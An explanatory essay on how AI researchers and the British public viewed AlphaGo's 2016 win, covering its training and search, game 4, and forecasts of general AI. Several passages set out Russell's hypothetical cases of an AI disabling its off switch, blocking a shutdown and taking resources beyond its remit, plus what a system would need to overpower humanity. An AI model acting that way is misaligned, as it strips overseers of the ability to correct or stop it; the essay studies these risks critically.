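# Did AI researchers in 2016 see AlphaGo as an existential threat? Their views on catastrophe and on jobs

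## The match, the public's fears and the question put to researchers

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. Reporters then asked researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) whether people should be afraid. Most of the researchers they quoted saw no danger to humanity in AlphaGo, but several, including Andrew Ng of the Chinese internet company Baidu, expected AI to take many people's jobs.

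### A win about ten years early

The match ran from 9 to 15 March in Seoul. Lee, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, had predicted he would win by a landslide. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. But Fan ranked far below Lee, and the Canadian AI researcher Jonathan Schaeffer had still expected Lee to win.

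Until then, the usual guess had been that a program would need about another decade to beat a professional. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the DeepMind paper on the victory over Fan, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) give figures that help explain why. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150. That makes roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences of play in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go, both too many for any computer to search. Chess programs instead look some way ahead and score the position they reach, but researchers believed that Go was too complex for anyone to produce a reliable score.

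Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the expectation in more detail to Ariel Conn (2016) in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*. Researchers had assumed that a Go program would have to work as human players do, breaking the board into parts, analysing each part and combining the results. Progress had stalled for years, and most of them thought somebody would first have to invent a technique for this. AlphaGo won without such a technique; its designers combined methods at least a decade old and ran them on more computing power than earlier programs had.

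### What the public feared

In the same month the British Science Association, a charity that promotes public interest in science, released a poll on robots and AI. Conn summarised it as showing that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity. The association's own headlines, which appear in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), are milder: 60% think that robots or AI programs "will lead to fewer jobs within ten years", and 36% believe that AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity". Someone can believe AI poses a threat and still think disaster unlikely, or expect fewer jobs without being frightened by the prospect. The headlines are a better guide than Conn's paraphrase, but they are no substitute for the questionnaire. Michael Szollosy of Sheffield Robotics,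 who wrote the Robohub piece, complained that the association had not linked to the full survey.

Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reports that the polling firm YouGov carried out the survey and received more than 2,000 responses. The story ran on 11 March, when Lee had lost two games and had three still to play, so the 36% could not have been reacting to his defeat in the match.

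Views on particular uses of robots were mixed. About 70% wanted robots to monitor crops and 49% wanted them to do domestic tasks for elderly or disabled people, but 53% would not trust them to perform surgery and 62% would not trust them to fly an airliner. Not all the experts who responded to the poll shared the worry about jobs. The UK-RAS network, a British robotics body, said there was nothing to worry about, citing a European Commission report that had found no evidence that automation raised or lowered employment. David Willetts, the association's chair, thought the bigger problem was that AI could not fill vacant jobs quickly enough.

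Other polls show how much the figure for catastrophe depended on the question. On 18 March, three days after the match ended, YouGov (2016) reminded 5,018 British adults of AlphaGo's win and asked whether AI's possibilities made them more excited or more afraid. No answer drew more than 37%. When YouGov asked Britons that year to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI. That figure had reached 17% by the time of YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). In a poll for the broadcaster Sky, however, 41% of British adults believed that robots would destroy humanity as we know it, according to City AM's *Paranoid about androids*. These polls asked about different things. Somebody who thinks AI a threat may well think nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are bigger ones, and would then be counted in the 36% but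 not in the 5%. The British public of 2016 was uneasy about AI, but few people ranked it among the most likely causes of human extinction.

### The article of 22 March 2016

Conn's article compared these fears with the views of experts. It appeared a week after the last game on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Conn wrote that AI researchers were not worried that AlphaGo would soon lead to humanity's destruction, but that jobs were "another story". According to the article, even prominent researchers who did not worry about extinction, such as Ng, worried about AI's effect on the job market.

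Conn's article is thin evidence of what the field thought, though people have read it that way. Conn had spoken with "a few people" and quoted four, of whom only Victoria Krakovna and Russell were AI researchers. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist and Madeleine Clare Elish an anthropologist. Krakovna had co-founded the institute. Russell had drafted, and was the first to sign, a public letter in January 2015 calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). Conn names Ng but does not quote him. The sentence about AlphaGo and humanity's destruction is Conn's own summary, and no quotation from Russell or Krakovna in the article states it outright.

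The interviews still carry some weight. An institute that exists to reduce extreme risks had little reason to play one down, and if the people around it had thought AlphaGo was an emergency, this was the obvious place to say so. But a handful of interviews cannot show how opinion was spread among the thousands of researchers who were not interviewed.

### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002). A conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be horrible, but Bostrom counted neither as existential because humanity could eventually recover. By the same test, mass unemployment is not an existential risk unless it somehow did permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

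Narrow AI works only in the task or domain it was built for. General AI could learn and do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. The US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, used the same division in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and listed playing strategic games as narrow AI, along with translation, image recognition and self-driving vehicles. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, whereas AlphaGo was better than them only at Go.

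### Russell's argument for the risk

Russell explained in a 2014 essay how a machine that is good at its job could threaten everyone, and he did so again in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which Scientific American published three months after the match. His explanation does not depend on the machine being conscious or malicious, and he called the film version, in which machines spontaneously turn evil, "just silly".

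Russell starts from the way engineers build such systems, which is to give the machine an objective and have it look for the actions that score best. Human values are very hard to write down in full, so the objective will probably leave out something people care about. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want.

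A machine can harm something that its objective omits, even with no reason to attack it, because nothing in the objective protects it. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put the point in mathematical terms. If the state of the world depends on n variables and the objective on only some of them, a system that optimises the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", because doing so slightly improves its score. He compared this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

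Staying in operation also helps the machine achieve its objective. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A capable machine has a similar incentive to acquire money, computing power and raw materials, because they help with almost any task. If a machine with these incentives is better than people at achieving its goals, people may be unable to correct the mistake in its objective after they notice it.

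In an invented example, a machine runs a factory beside a river that carries 100 units of water a day. The factory makes 10√x widgets a day from x units of water, and the machine's objective is to make as many widgets as possible. At 81 units it makes 90 widgets and leaves 19 units for the town downstream. At 100 units it makes 100 widgets and the river is dry. The townspeople would give up ten widgets to keep some water, but the objective doesn't include the river, so the machine takes all of it. A less capable controller that never found the settings above 81 would have done less harm. If the town plans to shut the factory down after 10 days of a 30-day run, the machine would make 1,000 widgets, or 3,000 if it can block the shutdown. A second river of the same size would raise daily output to 141 widgets, so taking that water would also serve the machine's objective.

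Later writers have disputed the step about extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, grants that the step probably holds when a machine maximises something and so drives it to unusual levels, but questions it when the machine need only reach an ordinary value. In the river example, a machine that had to make exactly 50 widgets a day would draw 25 units and leave 75. Modest targets are not always safe, though, as the post's title indicates. A machine told to keep output as steady as possible might dam the river in case of drought.

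*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises another objection, that extremes are likely only when the machine knows its environment perfectly, which no real machine does. This objection seems weaker, because uncertainty about how the factory will behave gives the machine reason to be careful about widgets but no additional reason to be careful about the town.

Russell thought the problem could be solved. He proposed building machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human values. They would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by watching what people choose. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it calculates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 to a town. If it blocks the off switch and goes ahead, the average result is 0. If it leaves the switch alone, and the townspeople can tell a good plan from a bad one,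 they stop only the bad one, and the average is +50. Russell conceded that people are inconsistent and disagree with one another, which makes their values hard to learn from their behaviour.

Russell had less patience with colleagues who dismissed the matter. When some said we could just switch the machines off, he replied that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that. Others said superintelligence would never come, and he reminded them that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" on 11 September 1933 and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The anecdote shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence of when superintelligence might arrive. In June 2016, Russell thought there were "probably decades" in which to prepare.

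### Three questions in one

The question "did researchers see AlphaGo as an existential threat?" combines at least three questions and has no single answer, as Russell's position shows. He thought a future machine could endanger the whole human species, and he said so in the months around a match that alarmed many people, but he did not treat AlphaGo as that machine.

One question is whether AlphaGo itself was dangerous. Its objective, like the factory's, left out nearly everything people value, so the answer depends on what the program could do beyond a Go board.

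Another question is whether the win showed that dangerous systems were nearer than people had thought. Even a harmless program can be evidence about what later ones will be able to do, and researchers who had just been wrong about Go by roughly ten years had some reason to revisit their other forecasts.

The last question is whether researchers believed that any AI system, however advanced and however far off, could cause a catastrophe on that scale. Conn's sentence about AlphaGo doesn't answer it, because the sentence is limited to "soon". A researcher might have been unworried by AlphaGo because they thought the danger was decades away or because they thought there was none, and a reporter who asked only about AlphaGo would have heard the same reply either way.

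## What AlphaGo could and could not do

Whether AlphaGo could have hurt anyone depends on how it picked its moves and what it needed to pick them. DeepMind's January 2016 paper in Nature gives nearly all the details, though it describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee was much stronger, but DeepMind later said that it used a similar approach.

### Three rounds of training

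A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training changes those weights to improve its outputs. AlphaGo's main networks took in a description of the board and produced estimates about it.

Silver and colleagues began with a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. They trained it by supervised learning on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server, using the move the human played in each position as the correct answer. After about three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the network predicted the human's move in 57% of positions outside its training data, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

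To train the network to win rather than just predict a good player's moves, the team copied it and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. This was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every step before the end of the game. After each batch of games, the training procedure made moves from won games slightly more probable and moves from lost games slightly less probable. Training took one day and about 1.3 million games. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

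The last round of training produced a value network, which scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A score of +0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. When the team first trained the network on complete human games, it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games used in training and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so they are nearly the same example. The team therefore generated 30 million new games by self-play and took only one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

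### How the search picked a move

AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure that Go programmers already used, Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program runs a large number of simulations. Each one follows imaginary moves for both sides through a tree of positions until it reaches the edge of the tree. The program evaluates the position there and adds the result to the record of every move along the way. On the way down, it always takes the move with the highest value of

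Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position and a is a possible move. Q(s, a) is the average result, from −1 to +1, of the simulations that have tried that move. P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the number that have tried any move from that position. The constant c, which AlphaGo's designers set to 5, controls how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The formula therefore favours moves that have turned out well, with a bonus for moves that a strong human might play and that the search has not yet examined much.

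The program evaluated the position at the edge of the search tree in two ways and averaged the results. It used the value network and a rollout, in which a much cruder policy plays the game out to the end. The crude policy matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network.

Take an invented position with only two legal moves. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The search has run 900 simulations, 801 through A and 99 through B. Their average results are 0.20 for A (a 60% chance of winning) and 0.10 for B (55%). The square root of 900 is 30, so the two totals are

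A: 0.20 + 5 × 0.8 × 30 / 802 = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35

B: 0.10 + 5 × 0.2 × 30 / 100 = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40

The next simulation goes through B because the search has visited it far less than A, even though the policy network rates A higher and A has the better results so far. Suppose the value network gives +0.4 for the position this simulation reaches, and the rollout ends in a loss. The combined result is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3, which pulls B's average down from 0.10 to 0.096. If B keeps averaging about 0.10, about 20 more visits will shrink its bonus enough for the search to return to A. If B's results improve, its average will rise and the search will keep visiting it.

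When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, because a few outliers can distort a move's average result more easily than its visit count. The match version searched longer whenever the most-visited move did not also have the best average.

The P in the formula came from the network that had only imitated humans, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play affected AlphaGo's moves mainly through the value network.

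Removing any part of AlphaGo made it weaker. The full program on a single machine had an Elo rating of 2,890, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Removing the value network lowered the rating to 2,416, and removing the rollouts instead lowered it to 2,177. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1,517. Cutting the graphics processors from eight to one lowered the rating by about 700 points.

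### What it would have needed to be dangerous

This procedure had some unusual advantages in Go. The rules never changed, the program could see the whole board and simulate the consequences of any move perfectly, it had one clear reward, and it only had to place stones. A system that threatened people would have to work without most of these advantages.

AlphaGo depended heavily on fixed rules. In Go, White gets extra points for moving second, and AlphaGo's value network had learned the game with that compensation set at 7.5 points. DeepMind kept the 7.5 points in its handicap games to suit the network, although this departed from the usual handicap rules. A system that tried to take over a power grid would have to keep working when conditions no longer matched its training, as laws changed, equipment failed and operators rewrote procedures after noticing something odd.

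A perfect simulator is an even bigger advantage. AlphaGo's search could compute exactly how the board would look after any move, and AlphaGo could lose hundreds of thousands of practice games without consequence. Nobody has a simulator like that for a government or an economy. A dangerous system would have to learn a model of the world from incomplete evidence, and the model would have to stay accurate over long plans. The system also could not practise in the real world for long, because its early failures would alert people.

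Both players in Go can also see the whole board. A system in conflict with people would have to work out what they knew and what they were likely to do, and AlphaGo had no such ability. Its simulations used the same networks to choose moves for both sides. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, judged that it probably had no model of humans and no understanding that it was playing Lee rather than another computer. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and would have had good reason to point out signs of deception. He thought AlphaGo's strength was hidden in the early games only by accident, because of how Go works.

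The clear reward is less reassuring. A dangerous system would need an objective outside a game and enough feedback to tell whether it was succeeding, but such objectives are not hard to find, such as increasing a bank balance, which is as easy to read as the score of a Go game. Russell's argument is about machines that are very good at pursuing an objective that leaves things out, and even a precise objective can leave out a great deal.

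The best reason to think AlphaGo was harmless is that its actions were so limited. It could choose one of at most 361 points, pass or resign. It couldn't move the stones itself, so in Seoul Aja Huang of DeepMind placed them on the board. A dangerous system would need actions that affect people or the things they depend on, such as spending money, running code on other computers or controlling machinery. No sequence of Go moves can copy a program or disable its off switch. AlphaGo's simulator contained no off switch, electricity supply or people, so the search could not have evaluated a plan that involved them, however good AlphaGo became at Go.

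A narrow system can still be dangerous. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* suggested that similar learning algorithms could be used in financial markets, robotics and warfare, and a narrow program that aims a weapon can kill people. But that danger depends on where people install the program. To threaten humanity as a whole, the system or the people using it would also have to prevent everyone else from stopping it, and skill at one task is not enough for that.

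### Winning by a point and a half

AlphaGo was a small-scale example of an optimiser ignoring something its objective left out, in this case the margin of victory. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. A win counted as +1 at any margin and a loss as −1, so the 99% plan was worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the 80% plan 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If the designers had instead rewarded the winning margin in points, with nothing for a loss, the 80% plan would have been worth 16 points and the 99% plan about 1.5.

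Human players usually win by building up a lead in territory, so commentators looked for one, and several times they judged a position to be level when AlphaGo's own estimate put it well ahead. Yudkowsky thought this illustrated a general point. People had assumed that a strong player would gather visible territory, but territory was not part of AlphaGo's objective, and the best way to meet that objective turned out not to include it. This did no harm in Go, where nobody needed AlphaGo to win by a large margin, but the machine in the factory example treated the river the same way, and the town needed the water.

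AlphaGo's indifference to its margin of victory illustrates the mechanism, not a mistake in the objective. A half-point win counts as a full win in Go, so the designers got what they had asked for. After game 4, Yudkowsky weakened part of his claim. He had taken the even-looking positions as a sign that AlphaGo played too well for humans to follow, but he now allowed that they might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search. That doubt concerns AlphaGo's strength, not its indifference to the margin, which follows from the reward at any level of play.

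### Game 4

Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo began playing badly midway through. According to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Lee planned to take territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence and then invade it. He had been trying this since game 2 without success. His move 78, a stone in the middle of AlphaGo's area, surprised the professional commentators, and AlphaGo had not predicted it. DeepMind's data put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to a company post quoted on the website History of Information.

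AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and did not detect it until move 87. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, tweeted that the program "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of its value network. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that this output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commented on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and concluded that Lee's move did not work. If he was right, AlphaGo had a good answer and missed it.

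The search formula suggests why. For the same number of visits, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus 5,000 times smaller than that of a move with a probability of one half. Unless such a move looks good almost at once, the search spends very little time on what would follow it. This can explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for move 78, but not why it failed to find the right reply after the move was played, when it had time to search again. Huang later explained that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation. He said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness.

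AlphaGo then played a run of moves that made little sense to people watching. In *Wishful Thinking*, Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, blamed the program's objective. He pointed to moves such as 87 and 161, threats that an opponent can easily answer and that lose the player points or later opportunities. A human who is behind will usually try to keep the game close. AlphaGo's reward was the same whether it lost by one point or fifty, so it had no reason to protect points that could no longer win the game. Ignoring the margin had looked like calm strength in the first three games, but it now led AlphaGo to play moves that a club player would avoid.

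The eight moves between AlphaGo's mistake and the drop in its estimated chance of winning matter more to the question of danger than the loss. Rollouts gave the search an estimate of each position separate from the value network's, but did not prevent the mistake at move 79. The search did not change the networks' weights, so they could not learn from the game in progress. People had to find the fault and repair it. A system trying to overpower humanity would face far stranger responses than an unexpected move, and one this brittle would probably fail.

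But the argument from brittleness has limits. Lee found the weakness once in five games, and DeepMind said it had fixed it within about three months. Yudkowsky called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs". A system like that could do serious damage if people put it in charge of something important and trusted estimates like AlphaGo's 70% chance of winning.

### General methods and general systems

DeepMind said its methods were general, which led some people to think that AlphaGo itself was nearly general. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula experts had written by hand. Silver and colleagues stressed that AlphaGo's networks had learned from play, through supervised and reinforcement learning that could be used on other problems. In a post after the match, reproduced in Dicamaster's *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo*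 (2017), Hassabis repeated the point but added that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

Those two statements are compatible, because a method is general if engineers can use it to build systems for many tasks, even if each system is narrow. In DeepMind's earlier work on Atari video games, for example, the same learning method produced players for 49 games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each. AlphaGo could not process a chess position, because its input was a 19-by-19 grid that recorded features such as the number of empty points around a group of stones. To build a chess player, engineers would have had to prepare a new input and train new networks.

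The day before the match began, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that progress so far had been towards "general approaches for building narrow systems", which need not bring general systems much closer. He thought a general system would need, among other things, transfer learning, the ability to use what it has learned on one task to do another.

Brundage also doubted that the method was as general as DeepMind suggested. AlphaGo used some hand-designed features and relied on a large collection of human games. A team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, had built it. These were fair objections to the 2016 program, and DeepMind answered several of them over the next few years.

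### What came after

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. It started from random play, and after three days of playing itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In December 2017, AlphaZero applied much the same algorithm to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, training separately for each game. Two years later, MuZero no longer needed a simulator that contained the rules. It learned its own model of how a game would develop and used that model to search ahead. It played Atari games as well as board games.

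All of this came directly from AlphaGo's methods, and it no longer required human examples or a perfect simulator, both of which AlphaGo had needed. But the reward was still a game score, and the only actions were moves in a game. MuZero was a more general method than AlphaGo, though each trained player was still narrow.

Agents built on language models supplied most of what was still missing. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and an agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent can take a task in ordinary words, work with partial information, and act by running code or sending messages. One model can do this across many subjects without new training for each. That breadth came mostly from learning to predict text at a very large scale, with little contribution from AlphaGo.

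Developers of language models still usually train a network as AlphaGo's designers did, by having it imitate people first and then improving it by reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is much older than AlphaGo, and the algorithm that Silver and colleagues used for self-play dates from 1992. Speaking in Seoul in 2026, Hassabis said that the modern era of AI began there with the match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026). He may be right about when companies and the public began to take AI seriously, but the claim overstates AlphaGo's role if it is meant to explain where today's agents got their abilities, because the ability to act outside a game came mainly from language models.

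## What researchers said the win meant for the future

AlphaGo could only play Go, so researchers who commented on the match mostly discussed the systems that might come after it. They disagreed about how much one game could show about those systems, and some of the best-known researchers have since changed their minds about the danger.

### Reactions to the match

Lee lost the third game on 12 March, and with it the match. Russell told the news agency AFP that AI methods were progressing much faster than expected, which made the question of the long-term outcome "more urgent". According to Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, Russell wanted an entirely new research discipline to keep increasingly powerful systems under human control. Even if AlphaGo itself was not dangerous, faster progress would leave less time for that research. For example, if the research takes 30 years and people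 had expected to have 50, they could still finish in time after losing ten years, but not after losing 25.

Russell was less impressed by the program's design, telling Conn that "from 10,000 feet" there was nothing radically new in it. He had hoped Go would force somebody to invent a technique for breaking a problem into parts, which a machine acting in the real world would probably need. Instead, the match brought no progress on that technique and suggested that old methods were stronger than he had thought. He added that he was glad the score wasn't 5-0.

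Krakovna drew a bolder conclusion from the same design. AlphaGo combined two existing methods, deep reinforcement learning and tree search, so she inferred that researchers could make large advances by combining existing components in the right way. She said general AI might require fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. Others had noticed the combination in January, after the result against Fan Hui. The AI researcher Bart Selman called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning and algorithmic search, and Francesca Rossi of IBM thought the techniques were general enough for uses beyond games, according to *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016). Still, AlphaGo's success shows only that existing methods can achieve a lot when combined, not how many new ones general AI would need.

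Anders Sandberg, a specialist in future technology at Oxford, told AFP that Lee's defeat was "not the beginning of the end of humanity", as long as people aimed for safe and beneficial AI rather than just highly capable AI. He said a lot of research remained before anyone could trust such systems.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, of Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, didn't see why anyone would speak of fear. He welcomed the result as a scientific advance that raised hopes for health and space exploration. Those hopes are good reasons to want the technology, but they don't address Russell's concern that machines could cause harm while doing useful work.

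Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, had spent decades developing the kind of neural network that AlphaGo used. In *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (Maclean's, 2016), he compared AI to a backhoe, which can dig a hole in the road but can also knock your head off. He thought it would be silly not to develop backhoes because of that danger. He expected harm to come from people who misused AI, so he wanted to improve the political system rather than "cripple this technology". The comparison covers misuse well, but it doesn't cover Russell's coffee robot, whose owner means no harm, because a backhoe has no objective that staying switched on would serve.

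Hinton also thought that human-level machines would need about as many adjustable connections as the brain. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 trillion and that the largest networks had about a billion. The size of this gap helps explain why he refused to forecast more than five years ahead. Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years if the largest networks doubled in size every year, but less than seven if they doubled every four months.

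Hassabis was confident in DeepMind's approach but modest about its progress. The morning after game 1, he told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that the only way to build intelligence was to have systems learn from the ground up. But he pointed out that Go players can see the whole board, unlike players of poker or the video game StarCraft, and that no robot could yet clean a house, because every house is different and changes from day to day. DeepMind had an ethics board, but he said the company's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments. "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about," he said in a magazine interview quoted in the blog post *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). As the head of an AI company, he had an obvious interest in saying so, though his examples fit what AlphaGo could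 and could not do.

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took human-level AI seriously without treating it as a threat. His slides for *Creating Human-level AI* list "sharing power" as the hard problem. *The Advance of AI* (Grierson, 2018) counted him among the leading researchers who doubted that computers would dominate people any time soon. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he later called human-like AI "inevitable", urged people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and opposed regulation based on fear. Sutton's colleague Michael Bowling told Grierson that machine learning researchers felt much less existential fear than the public did. Bowling would fit every robot with a stop button, but he limited that reasoning to systems people might deploy in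 the near future.

### LeCun's cake and Yudkowsky's jumps

A post on the technology site Slashdot went much further than Krakovna, claiming that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. If intelligence was a cake, he wrote, unsupervised learning was the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In unsupervised learning, a system finds patterns in data without labels or rewards. LeCun said researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, and that there might be other obstacles they didn't yet know about.

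AlphaGo had learned only by supervised and reinforcement learning, so on LeCun's account even a superb Go program revealed little about unsupervised learning, which he considered the most important part of intelligence. LeCun had a competitive motive to play down the win, because Facebook had its own Go program, which had not yet beaten a professional. He had also questioned how much AlphaGo depended on recorded games between humans, according to Netimperative (2016). AlphaGo Zero learned without any such games in 2017, but it still relied on reward from the game rather than unsupervised learning.

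In April 2017 LeCun still thought machines as intelligent as people were decades away and a robot takeover even less likely, Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*. Two years later he revised his cake analogy to make self-supervised learning the bulk of the cake, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). In self-supervised learning, a system predicts one part of its data from the rest, which is how developers train language models on text. LeCun was right that AlphaGo lacked a very large ingredient of intelligence, but researchers found a workable version of it sooner than his tone in 2016 suggested.

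Yudkowsky was the most alarmed. Ng had compared worrying about the outcome of general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that it had taken only five months to get from landing one person on Mars to overpopulation, meaning the five months between AlphaGo's games against Fan and Lee. He expected AI to advance in jumps, because a company with one big insight can immediately pour staff and computing power into it. He also thought the match supported him in an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI developers to trade components and advance together, but DeepMind had passed everyone else without buying components from other Go companies.

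Yudkowsky also believed that programs spend very little time near human level. He joked that AI had been about as good as the best human Go players for one week in late January. AlphaGo's loss in Game 4 is evidence against this, and he admitted afterwards that programs might stay partly superhuman but still beatable for longer than he had thought. His claim about jumps depends on how sudden AlphaGo's rise was, which Brundage had examined the day before the match.

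### Whether the win came ten years early

Hassabis (2016) described the victory in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* as a milestone reached a decade early. Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone, had given Wired a forecast of that kind. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on when a program would beat the best players, and some had expected it sooner. Bowling had told him about a year earlier that it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted a superhuman program in four years, which Brundage counted as a miss of one year.

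Brundage needed to show only that experts had not agreed on a forecast of ten years, and Bowling's answer is enough for that. But a critic could accuse Brundage of relying on cherry-picked forecasts, as he accused others of doing. A single trend line can come close by luck, and Brundage conceded that progress had slowed in the years after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

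Brundage also argued that DeepMind's resources explained part of the jump. Facebook had one or two people working on its Go program, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 on AlphaGo, which was closer to IBM's effort on Deep Blue. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Crazy Stone, a leading Go program, used no graphics processors, and none of the other Go programs he checked seemed to use more than about 36 ordinary processors. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program, and perhaps no higher than the newest version of Zen. Nobody yet knew how much of AlphaGo's strength came from training on human games.

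AlphaGo's rivals were improving quickly too. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months using its own neural networks, which weakens Yudkowsky's picture of one company leaping ahead of a stagnant field. But hardware cannot fully explain AlphaGo's lead. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics processors, eight times as many as the standard single-machine AlphaGo, though fewer ordinary processors, and it was still weaker. Brundage thought these adjustments should make people at least slightly less surprised, but he still considered the victory over Fan impressive.

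The cause of the surprise determines how much it should change anyone's forecast for general AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that existing methods can go much further than people believe on hard problems of every kind. The researcher also thinks a win by 2016 had a 50% chance if this is true and a 20% chance if it is false. After the win, the researcher's estimate should rise from 30% to 52%. Now suppose instead that such a large team with so much hardware had a good chance of winning either way, say 60% if the idea is true and 45% if it is false. The estimate should then rise only to 36%.

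The numbers are invented, but they show where the researchers disagreed. Krakovna took the win as a sign that existing methods were stronger than people had believed, while Brundage pointed to other possible causes. Hinton's reaction fits Brundage's account. The speed surprised him, but he said that in 2014 he would have believed an excellent team pushing hard for a year could "maybe" do it. LeCun's objection would apply even if the researcher became certain of the idea, because LeCun thought general AI required a different kind of learning.

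### What more computing power did

Brundage's analysis also gave reasons to expect faster progress. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and the change in hardware alone moved its Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. Brundage inferred that human skill may cover a fairly small part of the possible range. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, with the same algorithms and the computers of that time, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Yudkowsky held much the same view, but Brundage supported it with measurements. Brundage saw the same pattern in Atari games, where programs had been roughly level with people only around 2014 and 2015 and by early 2016 averaged about six times the human score.

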